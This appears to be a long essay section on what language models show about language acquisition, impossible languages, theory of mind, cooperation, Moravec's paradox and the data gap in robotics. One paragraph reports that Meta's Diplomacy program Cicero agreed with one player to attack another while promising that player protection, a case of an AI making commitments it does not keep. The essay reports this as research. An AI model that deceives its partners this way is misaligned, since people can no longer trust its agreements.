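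Models at this scale do much worse on the constructions linguists use in the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, which tests these constructions. It did hardly better than chance on forming questions, and training on up to 50 million words didn't help. In another experiment, models trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not follow the structure-based rule for turning statements into questions.

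Other models trained on the same 10 million words of transcripts did hardly better than chance on sentences such as *Which book did you file without reading?*, in which *which book* is the object of both *file* and *reading*. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir ran that test. Katzir, a linguist, is one of Piantadosi's main critics.

The models also seem to learn differently from children. According to Bazin and colleagues, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from speech involving children or from Wikipedia. Charpentier and colleagues describe a comparison in which children used *a* before *the*, while models learned *the* first. In the 2025 competition, models could also get feedback from a larger model, loosely as a child does from a parent. None of the models that got feedback did better than those that only read text.

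Bazin and colleagues reasonably conclude that BabyLM has neither refuted nor confirmed the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. A model might fail because it is a transformer rather than because it lacks a universal grammar, and another general design might learn more from the same text. Children also see what people are talking about, which models trained only on text don't. But no model has yet learned as much as a child does from as little language, so we can't yet use one to show that children need no inherited grammar.

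### Impossible languages

In a 2023 essay in The New York Times, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull also argued that language models can learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease, so they can't explain why people acquire only the possible ones. This objection doesn't depend on the number of words.

An impossible language breaks a restriction that all known languages obey. For example, it might form the negative by putting *not* after the third word of every sentence. No known language has a rule that counts words this way. Adults can learn such a rule as a puzzle. However, a 2003 brain-imaging study found that activity in Broca's area increased as people learned real grammatical rules but not as they learned invented rules of this sort.

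In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 100 million words of English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, one reversed them, and others moved verb endings four words later. The models generally learned the altered versions less well than English, and they learned the randomly shuffled text worst. This seemed to refute Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible human languages equally well.

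Some of the difference comes from the text rather than the learner. Ten different words can be arranged in 10!, or 3,628,800, orders, so randomly shuffling a ten-word sentence can add as much as ln(3,628,800), or about 15, to the total prediction penalty, or 1.5 per word. Even a perfect learner would do worse on that text. Reversal is a better test because it doesn't change the probability of a whole sentence. If a model learns reversed text less well, the difficulty comes from the model.

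*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. A small GPT-2 model reached an average penalty of 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a version whose negation depended on odd and even numbers, and 1.81 on a reversed version. The gaps are large, but each language had only one training run, so we can't tell how much of them was due to chance.

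Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald cite results like Kallini's in their 2025 article *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, and take a position between Chomsky's and Piantadosi's. They think models don't replace linguistic theory but are good evidence about what is learnable, and that models have "inductive biases that align with human language". An inductive bias is a tendency to draw some conclusions rather than others from the same examples.

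Critics reply that the evidence is selective. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the impossible languages that models struggle to learn are simply more complex or more random, and that models easily learned several others. On this view, one impossible language that models learn easily is enough to show that they don't learn as people do.

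Experiments on more languages have mostly supported the critics. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that models could largely distinguish a real language from its own impossible variants, but not real languages in general from impossible ones, because some impossible variants were easier to learn than some real languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended Kallini and colleagues' method to more languages and more kinds of alteration. Models learned the impossible variants as well as the originals, and sometimes better.

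Katzir argues more broadly that models are poor theories of human language because they confuse what is grammatical with what is likely. Chomsky's example, *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*, is perfectly grammatical but very unlikely. When models compare two similar sentences of this kind, they often give the grammatical one a higher probability, but a sentence's probability also depends on its meaning and on how common its words are. This is a fair criticism of Piantadosi's claim that models are good theories of language, but it isn't evidence that models fail to learn grammar.

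Neither side can test whether infants would learn an impossible language. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) points out that raising children with only such a language would be deeply unethical. It proposes testing models on pairs of languages that linguists can confidently classify as possible or impossible, then using the models as evidence about unclear cases. But a structure may be missing from the world's languages because it is awkward to use or because of historical accident, rather than because infants can't learn it. Until someone separates these possibilities, the ease with which a model learns an unattested language is only weak evidence that it learns differently from a child.

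The experiments contradict the claim that models learn everything equally well, since heavily scrambled languages are harder for them to learn even when the scrambling is consistent. They also show that models' tendencies only loosely match people's. This matters to linguists but hardly affects the bypass argument, because a program that could also learn impossible languages would be no worse at learning English.

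### Whether pretraining resembles childhood or evolution

An infant begins life with a brain that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a model begins with random weights. Comparisons of how many words each receives leave out this difference because they treat pretraining as the model's childhood. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's comparison of pretraining to evolution isn't literally true, but it is useful for interpreting the word counts. If pretraining takes the place of both evolution and childhood, some of the model's extra words make up for preparation that the child inherits, so the ratio of 4,000 to 1 doesn't measure how much worse the model is at learning.

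On this view, a model's success is also not evidence against universal grammar, because the model may have developed something similar during pretraining, as our ancestors did during evolution. A child might still need to be born with universal grammar.

However, genes can't pass on anything like the contents of a pretrained model. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, or less than 800 million bytes. Brooks gives the size of GPT-3.5's weights as 700 billion bytes, about 900 times as much. Most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and most of it is nearly the same in chimpanzees. Children can inherit a plan for a brain and ways of learning, but not a vocabulary or a store of facts. Much of what a model gets from pretraining therefore corresponds to what people learn after birth, so pretraining combines the roles of inheritance and learning, in unknown proportions.

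A pretrained model learning an additional language may be a closer match for a child than a model trained from scratch, since it doesn't start from nothing. In 2024, Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang almost as well as a person who had studied the same material. The material was about 250,000 tokens long, far less than a child hears in a year. But this test is closer to an adult learning a foreign language from a textbook, because the grammar book explained the rules and the model already knew many other languages.

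Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro predict that a pretrained model should learn a new human language from little data but have as much trouble as we do with a language that breaks universal grammar. Kallini and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their models started with random weights. If the prediction held even when the two languages were equally predictable, it would suggest that pretraining gives models something like the preferences Chomsky attributes to our genes.

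For engineers, it makes little difference which comparison is better. They can supply as many words as the model needs, and fluent models show that a learner with abundant text doesn't need special grammatical machinery. Each generation of early speakers, however, had to learn within a few years from what a small group of people happened to say, using a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Under those limits, an inherited preference for nested structure might have been essential, or a larger general-purpose brain might have been enough. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, at least twice as many as a chimpanzee's. Nobody has built a model that matches a five-year-old after a single pass through 50 million words. Such a model would be good evidence that a larger general-purpose brain was enough.

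## Do text-trained models understand other minds?

If the hard step in the evolution of language was the shared intentionality that Tomasello describes, a model that has learned grammar from text may still lack the ability that made grammar useful. To test whether text can also teach a model to deal with other minds, researchers have mostly used false-belief stories like those they give to children, which measure only theory of mind.

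### A mislabelled bag

In one story, a bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, but she reads the label. Someone who keeps track of what Sam knows will expect her to believe that the bag contains chocolate. GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, gave that answer a probability of 99%.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed one detail, making the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to the answer that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. In another test, an accidental extra space in the text changed the model's preferred answer.

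In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), Kosinski used the original story to argue that theory of mind may emerge in models as a by-product of learning to predict text. Stories are full of people who believe different things, and a model predicts them better if it keeps track of who believes what. In the first version of the study, the best model performed at about the level of nine-year-olds.

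After criticism, Kosinski made the test stricter. The version published in 2024 has 40 tasks. Each consists of a false-belief story, three versions in which the character isn't mistaken (in one, Sam opens the bag first), and copies of all four with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. The model answers two questions about each story and must get all 16 right to solve the task. The oldest models solved no tasks, two models from the GPT-3.5 generation solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds did in earlier studies. If a model's errors are independent, 20% and 75% correspond to about 90% and 98% correct on each question, which is a smaller difference.

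Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave several kinds of test to 1,907 people and three models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. All three models did almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones. GPT-4 also did better than people at recognizing irony, understanding hints and explaining why characters lie or mislead.

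Strachan and colleagues confirmed that the GPT models did badly on altered stories like Ullman's. But the 757 people who read these stories also failed on half of the alterations. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the models still did significantly worse than the people. A failure on an altered story is therefore some evidence against a model, but weaker evidence than it would be if people always got such stories right.

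### Newer models and harder stories

A newer model may have read Ullman's altered stories during training, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new ones with the same kinds of alteration for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). They tested GPT-5, a Claude model, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini, all reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A model got full marks only if it gave a correct answer and a sound explanation.

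The table compares these models' average scores with GPT-3.5's results. The last three rows are for altered versions of a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and John comes back.

| Alteration | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the right belief | Average score of four reasoning models on similar stories |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 0% | 94% |
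| Sam can't read | 0% | 81% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | 2% | 94% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 10% | 88% |
| The containers are transparent | 0% | 13% |
| The cat sits on top of the containers, not inside them | 0% | 0% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | 0% | 100% |

The newer models did far better, except where the returning character could see where the object had been moved. In one of the new stories, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. In its written reasoning, the Claude model classified this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

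De Haan and colleagues think the models fail here because the difference is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. The Claude model's reasoning also fits Ullman's suspicion that models recognize a familiar plot and complete it. But the stories are not entirely clear, because Ullman's versions end by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which could suggest that he hasn't noticed the cat yet. Testing people on the same stories would show how much the models' low scores mean.

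Other tests use harder stories. *FANToM* (2023) uses conversations in which some characters miss part of what the others say, and a model gets credit only if it answers every question of a given type correctly. Early models did poorly. De Haan and colleagues collected later results, in which reasoning models did much better than most others. This scoring exaggerates differences in reliability. A model that answers each of five questions correctly 90% of the time gets all five right only 59% of the time, while a model that is 99% reliable on each question gets all five right 95% of the time. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models more reliably find answers that earlier models could sometimes find, rather than having a new kind of ability.

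Models score even lower on stories from ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories they get wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion weights did only slightly better than chance on these stories. The scores are low partly because the program selects stories for their difficulty. Further training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. This could mean that models can learn to track beliefs from the right examples. It could also mean that they learned to pass the test without learning anything more general, which Ullman warned can happen once researchers publish a way of generating test stories.

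Scores also vary between abilities. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models, including GPT-5.1, more than 8,000 questions of 46 types. They found large differences between models and some persistent weaknesses. Companies have since released stronger models, which may not have some of these weaknesses.

### What the tests measure

Better scores haven't ended the dispute, partly because researchers mean different things by theory of mind. Hu and colleagues distinguish giving the same answers as people from reaching those answers in the same way. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot would pass the mirror test for self-recognition in animals without recognizing itself. Similarly, a model might correctly predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen, where she left it, only because forks are usually in kitchens.

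Altered stories are meant to expose such shortcuts. Ullman argues that a few failures can matter more than many successes. If a program gets a hundred small multiplications right but can't multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorized the small ones. Hu and colleagues reply that harder stories also test other things, such as whether the reader remembers what "transparent" implies. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend ruling out simpler explanations one at a time, including learned associations, as researchers do with animals. Decades of such work on apes have narrowed the question but not settled it.

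A model can also reason well and still not match people's answers. In one of the stories Strachan and colleagues used, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The expected answer to whether Lisa knew the curtains were new is no, but GPT-4 usually answered that the story doesn't say, which is strictly true. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 always answered that the speaker didn't know. Its low score on the original question came from caution rather than a failure to work out what Lisa knew.

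Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It scored better than people on the original question because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know. In new stories, it was no more likely to say the speaker knew when the text implied this than when the text gave no hint either way.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues raise a more serious objection in *Position* (2024, presented at a conference in 2025). They argue that most tests measure whether a model can predict what someone will do (literal theory of mind), not whether it uses that prediction when it acts (functional theory of mind). We expect a person who can predict someone's behavior to use the prediction, but we can't assume this of a model.

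One example is a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who makes the same move 100 times in a row. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a player who always plays paper averages 1 point a round, while one who plays at random averages 0. The largest Llama 2 model predicted the opponent's next move correctly 97% of the time. It would have averaged about 0.95 points a round if it had acted on its predictions, but it averaged about 0.03, almost the same as random play.

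The predictions and the moves came from separate prompts, so the model couldn't see its prediction when it chose a move. The models also date from 2023 or so, and current ones would probably do better in such a simple game. But the same gap appeared in GPT-4. Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had it play a repeated game in which both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. When its partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 could predict the pattern but kept choosing its own favourite. It began to alternate when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing, and people then coordinated with it more successfully.

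In this case, changing the instructions was enough to get the model to act on its predictions. The gap between prediction and action is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the underlying ability, but good evidence that a high score on a story test doesn't predict how the model will treat a partner.

### Common ground

Shared intentionality requires partners to have common ground as well as to act on correct predictions about each other. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) tests whether models can distinguish common ground from private knowledge. Two copies of a model play people with different professions and see the same four words. They win by choosing the same word without communicating.

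Suppose one copy plays a baker and the other a sailor, and the words are *flour*, *anchor*, *salt* and *house*. Both players know who has been told what. The best choice depends on this:

- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose *salt*, which suits them both.
- If the baker knows about the sailor but the sailor doesn't know about the baker, both should choose *anchor*, because the sailor has no way to identify the baker's word or the shared one.
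- If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose *house*, an ordinary word that has nothing to do with either.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When just one player knew, most of the 13 other models did so only 20 to 30% of the time. That is still better than chance, since two players choosing at random would both pick *anchor* once in 16 games. The usual mistake was that the better-informed player chose its own word or the shared one, as if its partner knew as much as it did. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to think about the other player's knowledge.

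Gemini 3.1 Pro had advantages because it had generated the word lists and played with a copy of itself. Most of its competitors were small open models with at most 31 billion weights, so we can't tell from this experiment how other companies' best models would do. The experiment does show that a text-trained model can sometimes reason correctly about what two players both know.

People also build common ground as they talk. In 1986, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had one person describe 12 abstract figures so that another could put them in order, and repeated the task six times. One figure, first described as a person ice skating with two arms out in front, became "the ice skater". The average description shrank from 41 words to 8. When Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tried a similar task with models in 2024, the models could understand a partner's shorter descriptions but didn't shorten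 their own. Some did, but only with heavy prompting.

Models also rarely check that they have understood. Omar Shaikh and colleagues (2025) compared recorded conversations and found that people asked for clarification three times as often as models did. Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either all at once or in pieces over several turns. The models scored 39% lower on average when the tasks came in pieces, partly because they guessed missing details early and didn't recover from wrong guesses.

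This may have more to do with training than with ability. After pretraining, developers usually have people compare replies, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Michael Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that people judging a single reply tend to prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, even when the question would have led to a better answer later. Models trained on ratings that took later turns into account became better at asking clarifying questions.

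There is less evidence about joint commitments, which should hold even when a partner finds a better option. Cicero, a program Meta introduced in 2022, played the board game Diplomacy against people online and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. A language model wrote its messages to fit the moves it was planning at the time, but Cicero replanned as the game went on, and nothing in its design bound it to earlier promises. Peter Park and colleagues later described a game in which it agreed with Germany to attack England, then promised to protect England. This shows that a program can negotiate joint plans without being committed to them. It isn't evidence that machines are less trustworthy than people, who also break promises in Diplomacy.

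### A working competence or only its traces

These results fit two descriptions of what models have learned. The first is that they have a working competence in theory of mind. They can track what characters know in newly written stories, reasoning models do so more reliably than earlier ones, and at least one can use what its partner knows to coordinate with that partner. Evidence increasingly supports this description, although the remaining failures on altered stories suggest that the competence is uneven.

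This competence also bears on whether people learn to think about minds through language, as the studies of deaf children suggest. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* argues that if a model trained only on language can predict how people answer false-belief questions, language alone could in principle be enough to teach the ability. In 2023, Sean Trott and colleagues found that GPT-3 did better than chance on such questions but worse than people. Later models have done much better, so text can evidently teach more than GPT-3 learned from it. But their results don't show that a child could learn as much from the number of words a child encounters.

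On the second description, models reproduce the patterns that cooperation has left in text, without the motive behind them. The people who wrote the text often wanted to inform someone, but pretraining rewards a model only for predicting what they wrote. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a model that has only been pretrained may write more quiz questions, because quizzes often continue that way. It answers helpfully and consistently only after developers train it to.

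How cooperative a model is also seems to depend on this later training. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado (2025) had models choose between keeping their points and putting them into a shared pool, where the points would be doubled and divided equally. GPT-4o shared 96% of the time, while o1, a reasoning model from the same company, shared 20%. People also differ in how much they share, but such a large gap between related models suggests that training on text doesn't give models a stable motive to cooperate.

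Both descriptions could be correct, because one is about what models can work out and the other is about what they tend to do. The difference doesn't matter much to whether machines can learn to talk, since they already do. Neither shows that shared intentionality was easy to evolve, because the models learned from text written by people who already had it.

If shared intentionality was the hard step, it matters whether models learn that disposition from text or only its traces. If they have only the traces, engineers have obtained language without the disposition that made it possible. Even then, the disposition may not be hard to build. Natural selection may rarely favour informing others, but engineers can reward it directly, and they already do when they train models to give useful answers. Commitment to a shared goal is harder to reward, because someone who rates one reply at a time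 can't see whether the model will keep its side of an agreement later.

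## Why language came early in AI and late in evolution

Engineers built programs that write fluent essays before they built robots that can tidy a kitchen. Evolution produced the underlying abilities in the opposite order. Primates handled objects tens of millions of years before anyone spoke. AI researchers noticed such reversals long before language models existed, and their usual explanation seems to contradict the idea that language was a hard step.

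### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as adults, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers discovered that it was easier to program computers to reason than to see and handle objects. By 1965, programs could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play checkers well. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991, a desk-sized computer could play chess as well as the top 100 players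 in the world, but the only robots that could find and move the pieces were complex and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. We don't notice this skill because everyone has it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are bad at it. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi to 707 digits by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989, a computer calculated more than a billion digits. But Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take a billion operations per second, about the speed of a leading supercomputer of the time.

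Moravec's original paradox was about reasoning, not language, and he did not foresee language models. He expected robots to learn like small mammals by 2020, to simulate their surroundings by 2030, and to reason like people only between 2030 and 2040. He also counted common sense among the difficult abilities, complaining that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. But language models learned a good deal of common sense from text, without first learning to see or move.

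Erdil (2024) extended the explanation to language in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. He argued that language is a new skill in evolutionary terms, so it is not surprising that engineers built fluent chatbots before autonomous robots.

### Three things that "hard" can mean

Erdil and the hard-step theorists both start from the fact that language evolved late, but they seem to draw opposite conclusions. Erdil argues that evolution has had little time to refine a recent skill, so it should be easy to engineer. Hard-step theorists argue that language is recent because it was so unlikely to evolve at all. The two views conflict only if they refer to the same kind of difficulty, and at least three kinds are involved here.

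How refined a trait is depends partly on how long natural selection has worked on it. If language is between 135,000 and 600,000 years old, and a mutation with a 1% advantage takes about 55,000 years to spread, there has been time for only two to eleven such changes one after another, though more could have spread at once. Natural selection has worked on eyesight for more than 500 million years. These figures are only a rough guide because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, much of the power of natural selection goes to other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites.

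How unlikely evolution was to find a trait is separate from how complex the trait is. Someone who opens a combination lock after a million random attempts has found the same few numbers as someone who opens it on the first, and anyone who has the combination written down can open the lock immediately. Similarly, a trait may take billions of years to appear and still be fairly simple.

The remaining quantity is the number of recorded examples a machine can learn from. Neither a trait's age nor its improbability determines this number, as the table shows.

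| Ability | How long selection has worked on it | How readily it evolved | Recorded examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | More than 500 million years | Readily, since image-forming eyes evolved about 40 times | Billions of photographs |
| Handling objects | Tens of millions of years in primates | Gripping evolved many times, but hands as skilful as ours only once | Many videos, but very few records of force and touch |
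| Language | Probably hundreds of thousands of years | Only one known origin, after an unknown average wait | About 300 trillion tokens of public text |

Language could therefore have been very improbable and still be easy to engineer, as the bypass argument holds.

### Three explanations for the order

The same three quantities help compare explanations for why machines acquired some abilities before others. The age explanation is that machines first acquire the abilities that evolved most recently. The data explanation is that they first acquire abilities with many recorded examples. A third explanation is that machines improve fastest where a program can check the answer and someone will pay for the result.

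Six tasks can serve as a rough test. The dates are approximate, because people disagree about what counts as matching human performance.

| Task | When machines roughly matched people | Age of the human ability | Examples used | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1940s | Thousands of years | None | Exact |
| Chess | 1997 | About 1,500 years | Few, compared with search | The rules decide who wins |
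| Recognizing faces | About 2014 | Tens of millions of years | Millions of labelled photographs | Compare with the label |
| Transcribing speech | About 2016 | Hundreds of thousands of years | Thousands of hours of recordings | Compare with a transcript |
| Writing fluent text | About 2020 | Hundreds of thousands of years | Hundreds of billions of words | Compare with the next word, but not for quality |
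| Folding laundry | Not yet, though some robots can fold clothes | Tens of millions of years | Hundreds of hours or more | Possible, but slow |

Of the 15 possible pairs of these tasks, speech with text and faces with laundry are too close in age to rank. The age explanation puts 10 of the other 13 in the right order, but eight of those 10 include arithmetic or chess. Among the four tasks that machines had to learn from examples, it gets two pairs right and two wrong, which is no better than chance. It correctly puts speech and text before laundry, but wrongly puts both before faces.

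Machines learned to recognize faces earlier than the age of the skill would suggest because so many photographs were available. In 2014, Facebook's program DeepFace scored 97.35% on a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, compared with about 97.5% for people. It was trained on 4.4 million labelled photographs. Reading ancient scripts is the opposite case, a recent skill with little data. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so the age explanation predicts that machines would find these scripts easy. But nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, partly because only about 7,400 signs of it survive. Both cases favour the data explanation.

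The data explanation fails for arithmetic and early chess programs, which needed exact rules and computing power but no large record of human examples. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions per second. Moravec (1998) calculated that this took about a thirtieth of the processing power of a human brain.

Erdil estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, or 10^23 to 10^25 by age 30. Training the largest models already takes at least that much computation, and far more data than a person ever encounters. He reasons that if the brain is still better at something, its methods must be better, and that they should be best at abilities that are both old and valuable for survival. Abundant data can make up for worse methods. On this view, engineers could build chatbots because natural selection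 had done little to improve language and there was plenty of text.

Erdil's account explains faces as well as text, but it could explain most outcomes after the fact, so its predictions are better evidence. In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics, and much of software engineering, well before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Events so far support him. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set.

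The checking explanation predicts the same result, because a computer can check a numerical answer or test a program in seconds. Unlike age, it also explains why reasoning about law has progressed differently from reasoning about chess. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) suggests in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that AI cannot improve at legal reasoning as it did at chess because it can't write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which ones are good.

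The checking explanation fits laundry less well. A camera can tell whether someone has folded a shirt, and many households would pay for a robot that did it. The main obstacle may be the time each attempt takes. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days. If a robot took two minutes to fold a shirt, that many attempts would take almost 19 years. A thousand robots could do it in a week, but they would be expensive and would practise only folding shirts.

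### Whether there is a paradox at all

Narayanan goes further than these objections to the age explanation, arguing that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox and that it describes which problems AI researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is, but nobody writes papers about them. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, and researchers mostly avoid them. That leaves researchers discussing the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

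This effect can be strong. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. If researchers discuss all 50 tasks on which people and machines differ, but only 10 of the others, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is about −0.67, and they would see a strong paradox that does not exist across all 100 tasks.

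This is a good objection to the general rule, but it doesn't explain why machines mastered chess about 15 years before they could reliably recognize a cat in a photograph, when researchers had long been interested in both. Narayanan's other example, computer vision, is also less damaging to the paradox than he suggests. He notes that vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until it improved dramatically around 2012, thanks to newer graphics chips and ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s. But Moravec had always expected perception to improve once computers were fast enough. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as researchers' access to faster hardware. The success of computer vision therefore refutes the view that evolutionarily old skills would remain out of reach, but it is consistent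 with Moravec's argument.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever easy for machines. The programs that Moravec admired worked only in narrow settings with complete rules, such as stacking blocks. Reasoning about the real world requires common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. He suggests that reasoning may depend on much older abilities and be impossible to learn without them. Language models are some evidence against this, since they learned to reason about many everyday situations from text alone. But their uneven results on stories such as the one about the transparent containers suggest that he may be partly right.

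### The robot data gap

Robots are the main evidence that evolutionarily old skills remain difficult for AI. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model, whereas the largest reported set of robot data contained about one year of recordings.

The first figure is about right for text alone. The largest known datasets of 2024 contained 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Reading that many words at 240 a minute, day and night, would take about 90,000 years.

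Goldberg describes four sources of robot data:

- People can operate robots by remote control while a computer records every joint movement. This is accurate but slow.
- Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but poorly for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
- YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat images.
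- Robots that already do useful work can record it. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages.

Walking is another problem for the age explanation. Animals walked on land hundreds of millions of years before primates had hands, yet walking has been easier to teach to robots than handling objects. The main difference between the two is that walking is easier to simulate.

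Goldberg's one-year figure soon became outdated. According to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*, Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data in 2025, or about 11 years. In November 2025, Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours of data on handling objects, or about 31 years, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. The forecast for reaching 100,000 years of data therefore depends almost entirely on how fast collection grows. At a constant 10,000 hours a week, it would take about 1,700 years. If the total instead grew tenfold every year, it would take about three and a half years.

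Robots also may not need 100,000 years of data. A four-year-old can use a spoon and put on socks after about 16,000 waking hours. Generalist AI already had 17 times that much experience to train on. GPT-3 needed about 4,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard. The same ratio applied to a four-year-old's waking hours gives about 7,300 years. This comparison is rough because a child's experience also includes touch, which most robot data leaves out.

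### How well robots do on new tasks

Much recent progress in robotics has come from foundation models that learn many tasks and turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. The best known early example is Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023. Its developers started with a model that had learned from images and text on the web, then trained it on the same robot demonstrations as an earlier model, RT-1. In situations the demonstrations didn't cover, such as unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. The web text and images had taught RT-2 something useful about objects, so the bypass argument applies to robots to some extent.

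Later models have worked in more varied places. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 partly on data from about 100 homes. It could then clean up kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it still made frequent mistakes. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition held that year, included 50 long household tasks in simulated homes and provided about 200 demonstrations of each. The winning entry scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

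Newer robots have probably done better, but the gap with programming is still large. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The comparison favors software, because those tasks have clear instructions and an automatic test, whereas household robots have to work in unfamiliar kitchens and can break things if they make a mistake.

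### Brooks and the optimists

Robotics experts and company leaders disagree about how quickly this will change. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, among others, believe that training on large amounts of data will produce humanoid robots that can perform surgery, work in factories and act as butlers within a few years. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect human-like robots to take over people's manual work within decades. He thinks even humanoids with minimal dexterity are more than ten years from their first profitable use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February that Brooks still thought investors were wasting their money.

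Brooks bases his argument on why learning from data succeeded elsewhere. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all started from signals that engineers already knew how to capture. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, camera makers had done something similar for images, and writing had long ago divided language into symbols. People developed these technologies to send sights and words to someone far away or in the future. Nobody has developed an equivalent way to record touch, send it and play it back.

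This argument also explains why language in particular left so large a record. Speech is a signal made for someone else, so storing the signal is enough. But when someone ties a shoelace, most of what guides their fingers never leaves their body, so a recording of the movement would miss it.

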